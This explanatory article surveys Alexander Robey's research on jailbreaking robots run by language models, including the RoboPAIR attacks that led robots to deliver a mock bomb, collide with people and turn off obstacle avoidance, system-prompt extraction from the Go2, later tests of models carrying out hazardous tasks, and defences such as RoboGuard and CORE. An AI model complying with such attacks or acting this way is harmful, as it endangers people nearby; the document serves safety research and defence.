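# Alexander Robey on the physical risks of jailbroken robots

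## Background: Robey, jailbreaks and robots run by language models

Alexander Robey is a machine-learning researcher who studies how people can trick AI models into misbehaving and how developers can stop them. Since October 2024 he has argued that such tricks become a physical safety problem when the model controls a robot. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text that answers or acts on instructions in ordinary language. It normally produces words, but when connected to wheels, legs or arms it can produce movement, and an input that would have led to a bad answer might lead to an injury. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) first made this case by attacking three robotic systems. Talks and press interviews followed, and in 2026 *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Science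 Robotics*, called for different kinds of safeguards from those that chatbots have.

### Career and affiliations

Robey studied mathematics and engineering at Swarthmore College, then worked on a doctorate in electrical and systems engineering at the University of Pennsylvania from 2018 to 2024. His advisers, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas, also co-wrote his main papers on robots. His thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, is part of a field that studies how models behave when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make them fail.

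Robey's early work involved robots but not language. Around 2020 he was writing about control barrier functions, a mathematical method for correcting a machine's commands so that, if it starts inside a set of safe states, it stays inside. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, uses the same method to keep a robot within safety rules that an AI model infers from camera images.

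Robey turned to chatbots in 2023, and that October he and his colleagues at Penn released PAIR and SmoothLLM. PAIR is an automated method for finding a chatbot's weaknesses without access to its inner workings. SmoothLLM is a defence that randomly alters incoming text, which tends to break attacks that depend on exact wording. According to Robey and colleagues, testers in industry have used PAIR on commercial models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. In 2024 he helped to build JailbreakBench, a shared benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, and co-wrote a proposal to protect independent researchers who probe AI systems in good faith. ML Anthology's *Robey, Alexander* lists a 2026 paper on resisting attacks that unfold over several turns of a conversation.

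In September 2024 Robey moved to Carnegie Mellon University as a postdoctoral researcher under J. Zico Kolter and became a research consultant to Gray Swan, an AI security company. His CV, written while he still held both posts, lists May 2026 as their end date. A February 2026 paper lists him at Carnegie Mellon, but by 29 April Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) described him as a former postdoctoral fellow there, without naming a new employer. It is unclear where he has worked since.

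Robey's tie to Gray Swan is a relevant interest because the company sells protection against the kind of attack he writes about. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* offers automated adversarial testing, continuous red teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points) and security software that works while an AI system is running. Its customers include AI laboratories and businesses that use their models. Kolter, Robey's supervisor at the university, is the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and he co-wrote the *Science Robotics* article. When Robey asks for more testing and safeguards, he is therefore asking for the kinds of things that a company he has worked for sells. The tie is a weaker reason to doubt the 2024 experiments, because that paper came out about a month after the consultancy began and all five authors gave Penn as their affiliation, presumably because they had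 done the work there.

### Alignment, refusal and jailbreaks

After its first round of training, an LLM will continue almost any text, including a request for something dangerous. Developers therefore train it further to behave in line with human intentions and values, and they call this alignment. In one common method, people compare the model's answers and the developers adjust the model towards the ones people preferred. In *Would you trust AI to control this robot?*, the slides for a January 2025 talk, Robey described the goal as behaviour that is honest, harmless and helpful even when someone is working against it.

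Aligned models are meant to be harmless, so they refuse when a user asks for help with a crime. Robey's essay for general readers, *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, compares this with Google's SafeSearch, which keeps explicit results away from users. The comparison fits the purpose of refusals but only loosely fits the mechanism. A search filter is separate software that removes items from a list, whereas a model's refusals come from the same training that makes it helpful, and nothing guarantees that it will recognise a harmful request when the wording is new to it.

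A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Suppose a publisher trains a chatbot never to reveal the culprit in its detective novels. When one reader asks who did it, the chatbot politely refuses. Another reader asks for a book-club crossword with the characters' names as the answers and their deeds as the clues, and the chatbot writes one that identifies the murderer. The second reader didn't have to break into a computer, only to type a different request into the same box, because the training had covered the direct question but not the crossword.

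Some jailbreaks read as ordinary sentences. Others contain strings of characters that mean nothing to a person, which makes them awkward to use on a robot that takes only spoken commands. In his slides, Robey defines a robotic jailbreak as one that causes an LLM-controlled robot to perform a harmful physical action, so harmful text alone no longer counts as success.

By definition, a jailbreak gets a model to do something it would otherwise refuse. If a robot's model carries out a harmful command when simply asked, there was no safeguard to bypass, and the fault lies in the model's alignment.

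### How a language model runs a robot

For most of the history of robots, people have controlled them with joysticks or with programs written in advance for each job. LLMs are attractive because they let people with no training tell a robot what they want in ordinary language. Choi, in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, gave the example of Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot dog that can act as a tour guide with the help of ChatGPT. The Go2, a much cheaper robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, also used a ChatGPT model. Robey reported that its starting price was about $3,500 in 2024 and that an update let owners command it by voice.

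In the arrangement that Robey and colleagues studied, the LLM sits between the person and the robot's ordinary software. Suppose someone in an office asks a wheeled robot to find out whether the kitchen light is on. If the request is spoken, speech recognition first turns it into text. The LLM receives that text and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), which typically describe the robot and list its commands (the application programming interface, or API), such as driving to a place or taking a picture. The LLM then writes a short plan or a few lines of code for the robot to drive to the kitchen, take a picture and report back.

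The robot's own software then plans a route, turns the wheels and, if the robot has the right sensors, steers around obstacles. The LLM doesn't control these steps and can use only the commands in the API. If the API has no command for opening doors, the robot won't open one even if the LLM writes "open the door".

The robot also sends its position and sensor readings back to the model, which uses them to revise the plan. If the kitchen door is closed, for example, the model might send the robot through the corridor on the other side. This loop of command, movement and report continues until the job is finished or the model ends the attempt. This makes the robot a physical example of what AI researchers call an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, software or machines.

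One of the systems in the 2024 paper worked much like the office robot. It was a Jackal, a wheeled vehicle from Clearpath Robotics, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. The planner received a partial map of its surroundings, the user typed into a chat window, and conventional software without machine learning handled mapping and control. In other systems the model's output is closer to advice. In an example from Robey's slides, an LLM is given pictures taken from a vehicle and recommends waiting at a crosswalk for the green light and for the pedestrians to clear, then accelerating to 30 miles per hour.

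The division of labour matters for safety. In the office example, the language model has some information about what a kitchen is for, and the driving software has good information about where the walls are. Neither is specifically designed to check whether the robot should run the errand at all, though the LLM's alignment training may cover it. The driving software can't distinguish a valid command sent by a jailbroken model from one sent by a model that is working properly.

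Newer designs don't always need the written plan. Robot foundation models are large general-purpose models for controlling robots. Some of them, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), take camera images and an instruction as input and output movements directly. *RoboBRIDGE* (2026) tested three recent VLAs: GR00T-N1.5, π0.5 and SmolVLA. According to *the case for physical ai safety*, early attempts to connect LLMs to robots had disappointing results because the models handled space and physics poorly, and from late 2023 companies began spending billions of dollars on models trained with robot data.

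A safety engineer can have a person or a second program read a plan written in words or code and stop it if necessary. A direct model's output is harder to check because it is closer to a stream of numbers for joints and grippers, and its purpose is hard to tell from those numbers.

In practice the designs overlap. *RoboAware* (2026) describes a system in which generated code switches between separate skills and end-to-end models during a task. It succeeded more often than versions restricted to one or the other. General-purpose LLMs are also still used in robotics. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reported on a September 2026 test that gave control of real robot arms to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, and a model made for robots, MolmoAct2.

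Robey's vocabulary has changed with the field, from "LLM-controlled robots" in the title of the 2024 paper to "robotic foundation models" in the title of the 2026 article. The 2024 experiments concern models that write plans or code, and leave open whether the results carry over to models that output movements. Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* includes a research summary that raises the question of how far VLAs inherit the weaknesses of LLMs.

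### What an attacker can reach

Security researchers often begin with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want. Robey and colleagues use the term only for the attacker's level of access, and they distinguish three levels.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's design, the interfaces, the system's settings and the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Attackers get this access when a developer publishes a model. The paper's example is Dolphins, an open-source self-driving LLM from Nvidia that takes a short driving video and text as input.

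The Jackal is an example of partial, or gray-box, access. An attacker could access the LLM, its system prompt and the layout of the whole system, but the LLM planner could not adjust the sensors, bypass the API or control what the conventional software did. The category is a little untidy because it mixes what the attacker knows with what the LLM can control, but it fits a common kind of laboratory robot, in which a learned planner runs on top of older, hand-written code.

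In the black-box case, an attacker can only send requests to the robot and observe its responses. The Go2 is an example. Its owner talks to it, the request goes to a ChatGPT model in the cloud, and Unitree does not publish the system's inner workings. Robey concentrated on this level of access because an attack that needs only queries will also work for someone with more access. Any ordinary user of a commercial robot already has this level of access.

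An attacker with query access can't necessarily attack remotely. Robey noted in the essay that the attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 required physical access to the robots. The scheme also doesn't account for motive, so a bored owner and a saboteur may be at the same level.

### Where Robey has made his case

- 17 October 2024: Robey and his four co-authors release *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, and he publishes the robot-dog essay on his website. Wojcik (2024), in *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*, announces the work for the university.
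- 11 November 2024: *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, runs Choi's article, with quotations from Robey.
- 4 December 2024: *WIRED* covers the research in *AI-Powered Robots Can Be Tricked Into Acts of Violence*, which quotes Pappas.
- 24 January 2025: he speaks at Microsoft Research.
- 9 February 2025: he speaks at the Paris AI Security Forum. The talk, Robey (2025), in *Jailbreaking AI-Controlled Robots*, runs from refusal training to the need for defences and governance.
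- 24 May 2025: he speaks at ICRA, the International Conference on Robotics and Automation, which had accepted the 2024 paper.
- 19 August 2025: he gives a talk on the misuse of robots at the University of California, Berkeley.
- 29 April 2026: *Science Robotics* publishes *Beyond alignment*, with Robey as the first of nine authors.

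## The argument that jailbreaks now reach physical action

The 2024 paper, the robot-dog essay and the talks all rest on one short argument. Robey doesn't number its steps, but they come to this:

1. People can jailbreak language models, including the ones that companies sell.
2. Companies and laboratories are building robots on these models.
3. The weakness carries over when a model moves from a chat window into a robot.
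4. A robot's output is movement.
5. Somebody who jailbreaks the model can therefore injure people.

Hardly anyone disputes that people can jailbreak language models or that these models are spreading into robots. Robey wrote in 2024 that jailbreaks affected nearly every LLM in commercial use. That year, he and his co-authors found little research on security and privacy in robots run by large general-purpose models. Two years later, *SoK*, a survey of the field by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), started from 290 candidate papers.

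In his essay, Robey conceded that a targeted internet search turns up most of what people get out of jailbroken chatbots, so jailbreaking a chatbot, at least in 2024, gave a wrongdoer little that was new. Jailbreaking a robot matters more if it can make the robot physically hurt someone, such as by pushing a shelf onto them, because a search engine can't do that.

Experiments are needed to show whether the weakness carries over to robots, because a robot has more parts than a chatbot. A jailbreak of an LLM planner yields only a harmful plan. The robot's software and hardware must then carry out that plan before anyone gets hurt, and the plan may fail because the robot has no such command, a wall is in the way, or a safety system stops the motors. A VLA outputs movements directly, so there are fewer steps between a jailbreak and physical harm.

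### Robots as physical agents

Robey and colleagues call robots "a physical manifestation of LLM-based agents". Someone who jailbreaks an agent can use all its abilities, which may include running any code it writes, so the possible damage is greater than with a chatbot, where the attacker usually wants a single piece of information. In one trial the researchers got the jailbroken Jackal to look for the most harmful place for a bomb. It used its map, inspected a person sitting at a desk with a laptop, and picked a spot nearby.

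According to Robey, robots differ from software agents because they can hurt people directly. A software agent might wipe a company's files or send its money to a thief, but it can injure someone only through something else, such as a hospital's records. The 2026 forum post *open questions in physical ai safety* adds that engineers can rehearse a digital action on an exact copy of the system, hold it for approval and often undo it afterwards. For a robot, they have simulators that only approximate the world, and they cannot undo an injury such as a burn.

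The contrast is easy to exaggerate. Leaked data can't be made private again either, and a software agent can reach thousands of accounts from one computer, while a robot can reach only what is near it. According to the same post, a single robot's failure usually means one injury or one crash. A fleet can cause more harm because robots running the same model share its mistakes.

### The 2024 experiments

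Robey and colleagues tested whether the weakness carries over by attacking three systems: Nvidia's Dolphins, a driving model; a Clearpath Jackal with GPT-4o as its planner; and a Unitree Go2 robot dog with GPT-3.5. With each prompting method, they tried seven harmful tasks five times each, for 35 trials per system. The Dolphins tasks were to hit a bus, a barrier and pedestrians, drive off a bridge, enter a construction zone, and ignore a stop sign and a red light. The Jackal and Go2 tasks were to place or deliver a bomb, block an emergency exit, look for weapons, knock shelves onto someone, enter a forbidden area, secretly watch people and collide with a person.

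Their automated attack, RoboPAIR, uses language models to write and revise requests until the robot's model complies. They compared it with other ways of asking, including PAIR, the earlier attack on chatbots. Two human experts checked the results. The table shows how many of 35 attempted jailbreaks produced the harmful behaviour sought; the attack success rate is that number divided by 35.

| Way of asking | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
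|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for the harmful task | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Same movement, harmful purpose left out | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Fixed jailbreak written by hand | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

All three systems usually refused direct requests. Dolphins complied with five, all for the same task, ignoring the stop sign, which it never refused. Strictly, those aren't jailbreaks, since there was no refusal to bypass.

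Every RoboPAIR jailbreak attempt succeeded, a result that took only days to achieve, according to Wojcik. Robey told Choi that jailbreaking such robots was "alarmingly easy".

PAIR, an attack used on commercial chatbots, failed in most of the robot trials, which complicates the claim that a chatbot's weakness carries over to robots. It tended to draw out stories and explanations, or code that relied on commands the robot didn't have. RoboPAIR did better because it took account of the robot's own commands. The weakness did carry over, but the researchers had to rebuild the attack for robots, and the new version needed information about its target. For the Go2, they got the robot's model to reveal its hidden instructions, so the attack used more information than the label "black-box" suggests.

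They also had to infer which model the Go2 was using, partly from the robot's own answers. In case they had guessed wrong, they ran the attack with GPT-4 as well as GPT-3.5, and it succeeded in all 35 trials with each.

In a further test, the researchers got the Go2 to turn off its obstacle avoidance, after which it would collide with whatever was in its path. Unitree had included that switch among the commands available to the language model, so a jailbroken model could disable a safeguard against its own bad plans.

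### "Fundamentally unaligned"

The second row of the table shows the results that Robey and colleagues found hardest to reconcile with the idea of an aligned robot. After a system refused a harmful task, they asked again for the movement without mentioning its purpose. For the Go2's bomb task, this meant asking the robot to walk a short distance and sit down. The systems complied in 35, 32 and 34 of 35 trials. The researchers asked whether an automated attack was even necessary. They argued that chatbots are aligned until someone tries to trick them, whereas LLM-controlled robots are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs".

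The evidence supports only part of that. The three systems refused direct requests in 96 of 105 trials, so their training had some effect. A robot should normally walk when its owner asks, and whether walking is wrong depends on the surroundings. The result counts as a failure because the conversation still contained the first request and the refusal, so the model had access to the purpose when it agreed to the movement.

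But that also means the person asking had just announced a harmful aim, which is hardly a "non-adversarial" input. The researchers themselves list this way of asking among the jailbreaks. The results fit a narrower conclusion better, that the models' refusals depended on the wording of the latest request and very little on what came before it. Showing that robots are unaligned even when nobody is trying to trick them would require testing requests with no trick in them, and the best tests of that kind date from 2026.

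### Which steps the limits weaken

Dolphins wrote plans but did not drive a car, and Robey and colleagues counted a plan as a success if carrying it out would have been dangerous. This weakens the claim that a jailbroken robot's output is movement, because nobody knows what a real car's steering and braking software would have done with those plans. Because nothing moved, none of the 35 successes on Dolphins would count as a robotic jailbreak under the definition in Robey's slides.

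The Jackal is a middle case. Its planner did act through the robot's commands, but in the published bomb example the final output was a sentence naming a location. The researchers were also troubled that the jailbroken Jackal produced suggestions they hadn't asked for, such as using desks and chairs to bludgeon people, though these were also text. They required the requested action to physically take place only for the Go2, so its trials are the best evidence that jailbreaks can lead to physical action.

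No trial used an explosive, and the researchers report no injuries. This doesn't affect the claim that jailbreaks can control a robot's movements, but it weakens the conclusion that they can cause injury. The Go2 made the movements of delivering a bomb, but the harm would have come from the bomb itself. Three of the seven tasks it shared with the Jackal would hurt someone directly if a robot carried them out for real: the bomb, the shelves and the collision. Looking for weapons and watching people yield information, while blocking an exit or entering a forbidden area is dangerous only in some circumstances.

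A handful of successes on a robot already on sale is enough to show that the attack can work, but the small samples make "100%" a poor forecast for other tasks and other robots. If the 35 trials were independent, 35 successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 90%. But the trials were five repeats of each of seven tasks that the researchers had picked, and if the sample size is taken as seven, the lower bound drops to about 59%.

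The more serious problem is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are several generations old, and developers have had two years to train their successors against jailbreaks. The 2024 results can't show that people can still jailbreak the models robots use now, or that the weakness still carries over to the robots.

### Tests of newer systems

RoboPAIR, the 2024 attack, still works, though less reliably. Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested it in *RoboJailBench* on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model designed for robots. They paired each of 590 images from six collections with a harmful and a harmless instruction, and the model only had to accept or refuse. With no attack, it refused 88% of the harmful instructions. Under RoboPAIR, it accepted between 17% and 81% of them, depending on the collection, which works out at about 56% overall. One rival attack was more successful, with acceptance rates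 of at least 94% on four of the six collections.

The fall from 100% to 56% does not measure progress, because the tasks and tests were different. In the test by Yeke and colleagues, no robot moved, and saying yes to a still picture is easier than producing commands that a robot can run. They criticise earlier studies, including the 2024 paper, for relying on small, improvised datasets. Their own dataset is larger and more systematic, but their test was further from physical action than the Go2 trials were.

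Other researchers have found that current models will often carry out dangerous tasks with little or no trickery. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five unsafe tasks, first in text and then with the models controlling a two-armed robot. One task was to stab a doll. The others sounded more ordinary: put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster or a power bank in water, or mix two cleaning products that are dangerous together. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on the form of control.

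The pattern held on a real robot, where six models that directed the grippers' position refused 18% of 612 trials, and three that set the joint angles refused 41% of 252. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, refused none of its trials on the robot.

The models often misidentified objects. Some of these failures occurred because a model didn't recognize the hazard, so they can't be blamed on its values. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a version in which they gave the models a written list of the objects. When the models only had to write a plan for the robot, they refused the task with the can in 51 of 70 samples, the screwdriver in 53 and the power bank in 68. When they had the same list and controlled the simulated arms, they never refused any of the three tasks.

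This is better evidence than the 2024 paper had for the claim that robots are unaligned even without an attack. It also changes the argument slightly. Robey argues that a chatbot's weakness carries over to the robot, while these results suggest that a chatbot's refusals often do not, which would leave an attacker with less to overcome. The test has limits, since each task had a single wording, a language model labelled the simulated trials, and the stabbing task involved a doll rather than a person.

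In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) reported similar results with the same kind of robot and four of the same tasks. Four of six models refused to stab the doll in most trials, but no model refused any other task more than 5% of the time. Several people worked on both papers, so the second adds little independent confirmation.

In 2024, Robey and colleagues offered the reassurance that their three systems lacked the awareness and reasoning to carry out harmful actions without targeted requests and specific circumstances. That described the robots of the time but no longer fits the newest ones. Leet and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol by 33 percentage points on ordinary handling tasks such as stacking bowls and capping a pen. They also cite an evaluation in which a controller built on Astra damaged the hardware through unsafe actions, with no attacker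 involved.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a test of 22 language models, found a more favourable result. The best models, including GPT-5.2, recognised physical danger well but were weaker on social norms and on following safety procedures. Gemini 3 Flash had a risk rate of about 12%. These results needn't contradict the robot-arm trials, because a model may recognise a hazard when asked about it but not use that knowledge while steering a gripper. In the 174 real trials in which models went along with heating the can, Sun and colleagues found no mention of pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite those dangers in text.

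These tests all used general-purpose models or, in Google's case, a model that reasons about scenes. Robey studied VLAs separately in 2025 with Eliot Krzysztof Jones, an independent researcher who later joined Robey and colleagues on the *Science Robotics* article. Describing that article, Penn Engineering said only that robots could inherit the weaknesses of language models.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, tested VLAs with plain instructions. They built pairs of safe and unsafe tasks that call for nearly the same movement, such as handing a baby a harmless object or a dangerous one. They trained four models on the safe tasks only. In simulation, as the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the unsafe ones. On a real arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby, a VLA called π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. Many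 of the failures were probably due to clumsiness, since in simulation the same model finished 33% of the unsafe tasks but came very close to finishing 61%.

None of this was jailbreaking, because the models had never learned to refuse. When Chen and colleagues added examples of refusal to the training, the real arm completed only 0.4% of the unsafe tasks and did as well as before on the safe ones. An attacker would have to get a VLA trained this way past its refusals, and trials with plain instructions can't show how hard that would be.

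## Why robots need their own safeguards and physical limits

A chatbot's developer can treat instructions for building a bomb as harmful no matter who asks for them, and train the model to refuse. That approach doesn't work for a command like "walk forward", which, as Robey and colleagues pointed out in 2024, is harmful only if a person is in the robot's path. A robot would be useless if it always refused the command, but it would sometimes walk into people if it always obeyed.

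The danger of a request can depend on the circumstances for chatbots as well as robots. For example, a question about the lethal dose of a medicine might come from a nurse or from a poisoner. A chatbot is mostly missing information about the person typing, while a robot is often missing information about its surroundings, which a safeguard that reads only text can't detect.

Defences built for chatbots may not protect robots. Robey's SmoothLLM works best against attacks that depend on exact wording. The command "walk forward" doesn't, so it would probably get through, and it would still be dangerous with a child in the way. Robey also wrote in his essay that it was unclear how anyone could add a defence to a closed commercial product such as the Go2.

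### Hot water, a mug and a hand

When the *Science Robotics* article came out, Pappas gave the example of a robot pouring hot water, which is fine if the water goes into a mug but not if it goes onto someone's hand. Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford who co-wrote the article, uses nearly the same example in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) and points out that the kettle's tilt, flow and path are identical in both cases.

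The robot could have one of three safeguards. A word filter blocks requests that mention harm. A fixed force limit stops the arm when it pushes with more than a set force. A context-aware check compares the planned movement with what the cameras show.

| Situation | Word filter | Fixed force limit | Context-aware check |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks the robot to scald someone's hand | Blocks it | Misses it | Blocks it if it detects the hand |
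| User asks for tea while a hand is over the mug | Misses it | Misses it | Blocks it if it detects the hand in time |
| User asks for tea and the arm hits someone on the way | Misses it | Limits the force of the blow | Prevents it if it detects the person in time |
| User asks for tea and nobody is near | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it, barring a false alarm |

The force limit doesn't prevent the scalding, because tilting a kettle takes little force and the hot water causes the injury. The context-aware check can prevent the most kinds of harm, but only when it interprets the scene correctly, whereas the force limit doesn't depend on the cameras.

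### Hard limits against context

In a 2024 essay, Robey called for filters that place hard physical constraints on any robot that uses generative AI. These constraints limit the robot's movement, force, speed or location regardless of the AI model's output. He also called for alignment that depends on context. The 2026 article's term for this is context-aware safety, meaning safeguards that evaluate an action by the robot's surroundings and task as well as by the wording of the command.

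It is hard to make a robot's safeguards both independent of AI and sensitive to context. *A Systematic Review of Safety-Driven Approaches in Human–Robot Collaborative Systems* describes physical barriers, force limits and emergency stops as predictable, open to formal proof and independent of AI reasoning. But it takes judgement to recognise that the object under the kettle is a hand and that the water is hot. In a kitchen that no engineer has mapped, that judgement will probably come from another AI model, and any limit that model can change is only as reliable as the model itself.

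*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) describes a final layer for robot foundation models that keeps a robot's movements within constraints based on expert knowledge of the task. The layer kept several models safe across a range of tasks with little loss of performance. Writing every constraint by hand is demanding, so the paper proposes that language models could help design future layers. That would lead to the same difficulty, because the safeguard would again depend on a model.

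By 2026, Robey gave more weight to context. He told Penn Engineering that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most risks, but that AI-enabled robots need "a more layered approach".

### The three lines of defence in *Beyond alignment*

In *Beyond alignment*, Robey and colleagues argue that robots need layered, context-aware guardrails because people can trick them into unsafe actions. Penn Engineering lists three lines of defence from the article:

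- clearer written rules for the AI model, sometimes called a constitution, which developers can put in its system prompt;
- safety checks at several stages of the robot's system, so that one failure is less likely to compromise all of it;
- training on data that includes information about when an action is safe.

Written safety rules are easy to add, but at least one product lacked them. The Go2's system prompt, which Robey reproduced in his essay, told the model that executing commands correctly had absolute priority and contained no rule about people's safety. The weakness of such rules is that they rely on the same model the attacker is trying to trick. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) addresses this by giving a constitution, or set of written rules, to a second model, which checks what the main model proposes. The paper's test with RoboPAIR assumes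 that the main model has already produced a harmful answer.

Adding more checks helps less when they tend to miss the same harmful plans. Three checks that each miss 10% of harmful plans will together let through only one in 1,000 if their errors are unrelated, but one in ten if they all miss the same ones. Kim, Chen and colleagues warn in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) that models from different companies can share training data and design choices, so their errors may well be related.

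Training on safety data worked against plain instructions in the *HazardArena* trials, which did not include jailbreaks.

### RoboGuard

RoboGuard, which Robey and his Penn colleagues released in 2025, checks a language model's plans before a robot carries them out. It starts from general rules that people write in advance, which might include a ban on blocking emergency exits.

In the first stage, a separate language model uses a description of the robot's surroundings to reason step by step about what each rule means there. If the description includes an emergency exit at the end of a corridor, the general rule becomes a ban on stopping in front of that door. The model writes the ban in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must always, never or eventually happen, so that ordinary software can check it without interpreting English.

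In the second stage, software compares the robot's plan with these constraints. If they conflict, the software finds a new plan that obeys the constraints and stays as close as possible to what the user wanted. A robot told to park at the exit might stop a few metres short of it.

RoboGuard's designers call the model that writes the constraints a "root of trust", a computer security term for a component that everything else relies on. The model uses the rules and the robot's surroundings, so jailbreaking the planner doesn't by itself jailbreak the guard. In simulated and real-world tests with jailbreaking attacks, RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5% without making the robot worse at carrying out safe ones.

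That is strong evidence that a guard can contain a jailbroken planner when the guard has suitable rules and an accurate description of the scene, but a robot in an unfamiliar building may have neither.

### CORE

CORE, the 2026 system by Ravichandran and colleagues, needs no map and no rules for the particular place. It starts from a broad guideline, such as following pedestrian social norms, and works out the rest from camera images while the robot moves:

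1. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, looks for anything that matters for safety. It writes rules using four spatial terms: on, near, around and between. A wet-floor sign, for example, makes the area around it unsafe.
2. Other software finds the sign and the floor in the image and uses depth measurements to place them on a grid of 20-centimetre squares. For each square, it divides the number of "safe" observations by the total. Squares that score at least 0.5 form the safe area.
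3. A control barrier function, the method that Robey studied around 2020, keeps the robot inside that area. It uses the robot's distance from the edge, *h*, and requires that *h* never shrink faster than 0.25*h* per second. The robot can therefore approach the edge at 0.5 metres per second from two metres away, at 0.1 from 40 centimetres, and not at all once it gets there.
4. Among the movements that meet this condition, the software chooses the one closest to what the robot's own controller wanted. Standing still always qualifies, so there is always an answer.

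The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the 60 trials, the robot's controller was steering it somewhere it shouldn't go, such as past a line of traffic cones. In the other half, its route was safe and CORE only had to not interfere.

| Source of the safety rules | Safe trips completed | Unsafe trips prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 100% | 96.6% |
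| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules written by a language model before the start | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

The zero in the last row proves little, because the researchers chose hazards that obstacle avoidance can't handle. The comparison between CORE and rules written in advance is more informative, because both methods used a language model and the same control software. Only CORE could respond to what was in front of the robot, and it prevented more than five times as many unsafe trips.

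On a real Spot robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 safe trials and 13 of 15 unsafe ones.

### When the model that writes the rules is wrong

RoboGuard and CORE both resolve the tension between context and hard limits by using a model to judge which rule applies and conventional mathematics to enforce it. Ravichandran and colleagues attributed none of CORE's failures, simulated or real, to enforcement. The failures came from the model misjudging the scene or from software getting the location of what the model had found wrong.

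Some errors were only inconvenient, such as when noisy depth readings created phantom obstacles that blocked safe routes. The dangerous errors came from recognizing hazards too late. In two simulated trials, the model overlooked a hazard at a crucial moment and produced the right rule only after the robot was already where it shouldn't have been. The model took 4.1 seconds on average to process an image, during which a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel about two metres. A person can move a hand over a mug in much less time. CORE also controls only where a robot goes, so it can't stop an arm from pouring.

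On 100 test images, the model identified unsafe areas correctly 85% of the time. Looking again helps less than one might expect, because a hazard that is hard to spot once will probably be hard to spot a moment later. The researchers allowed for this by assuming that the robot would never detect some hazards and would detect the rest at a pessimistic rate. They could then guarantee that at least 90% of journeys would stay out of unsafe areas, provided that the robot detects hazards at least as well as they assumed. That may be good enough when a mistake would only damage a lawn, but hardly when a robot is carrying boiling water near small children.

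*A Systematic Review* lists control barrier functions among the mechanisms that hold regardless of what an upstream model outputs. In CORE, however, the model's output defines the barrier, so the barrier ensures only that the robot follows the rule the model gives it, even if that rule is wrong.

Attackers could exploit this. Someone who couldn't send messages to the rule-writing model might still be able to move the traffic cones. CORE's tests used unsafe goals but included no jailbreaks or attempts to fool the camera.

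### Rival designs

Barez wants safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. The zones would keep an arm from hitting someone even if the model mistook their hand for a mug. The robot still has to detect the person, but that is easier than working out everything that might hurt them. The zones also make robots less useful, since a care robot can't help someone out of bed without coming close to them.

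Stopping a robot isn't always safe. Kim and colleagues imagine a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. If a blanket rule rejects the robot's plan, it freezes while holding the pan. Instead, they propose that a model detects that the pan is hot and widens the safety zone around the child from 0.3 metres to 1 metre. A separate controller then enforces the new distance, slows the robot and sends it to a counter farther away.

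This is only a thought experiment, but it suggests a better division of labour than CORE's. If the model could enlarge the zone but never shrink it below 0.3 metres, a mistake would remove the child's extra protection but not the basic protection. Barez's independent limits would set the minimum, and Robey's context-aware safety would add to it.

Other researchers would rather build safety into the model itself. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) supports this with a theoretical argument that filters on a powerful model's inputs and outputs cannot align it. The argument applies most to filters that have to recognise harmful content, whereas a limit on a robot's speed works without recognising it.

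Robey has also worked on built-in safety, as a co-author of a 2025 paper on safety pretraining. Kim and colleagues discuss this among other proposals for built-in safety, and object that even a well-aligned model can face a hazard unlike anything in its training, and then nothing outside the model stops the robot. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) also acknowledges that training improves average behaviour, but says that it offers no protection against adversarial prompts. It notes that robot engineers rarely assume a learned controller will always behave correctly.

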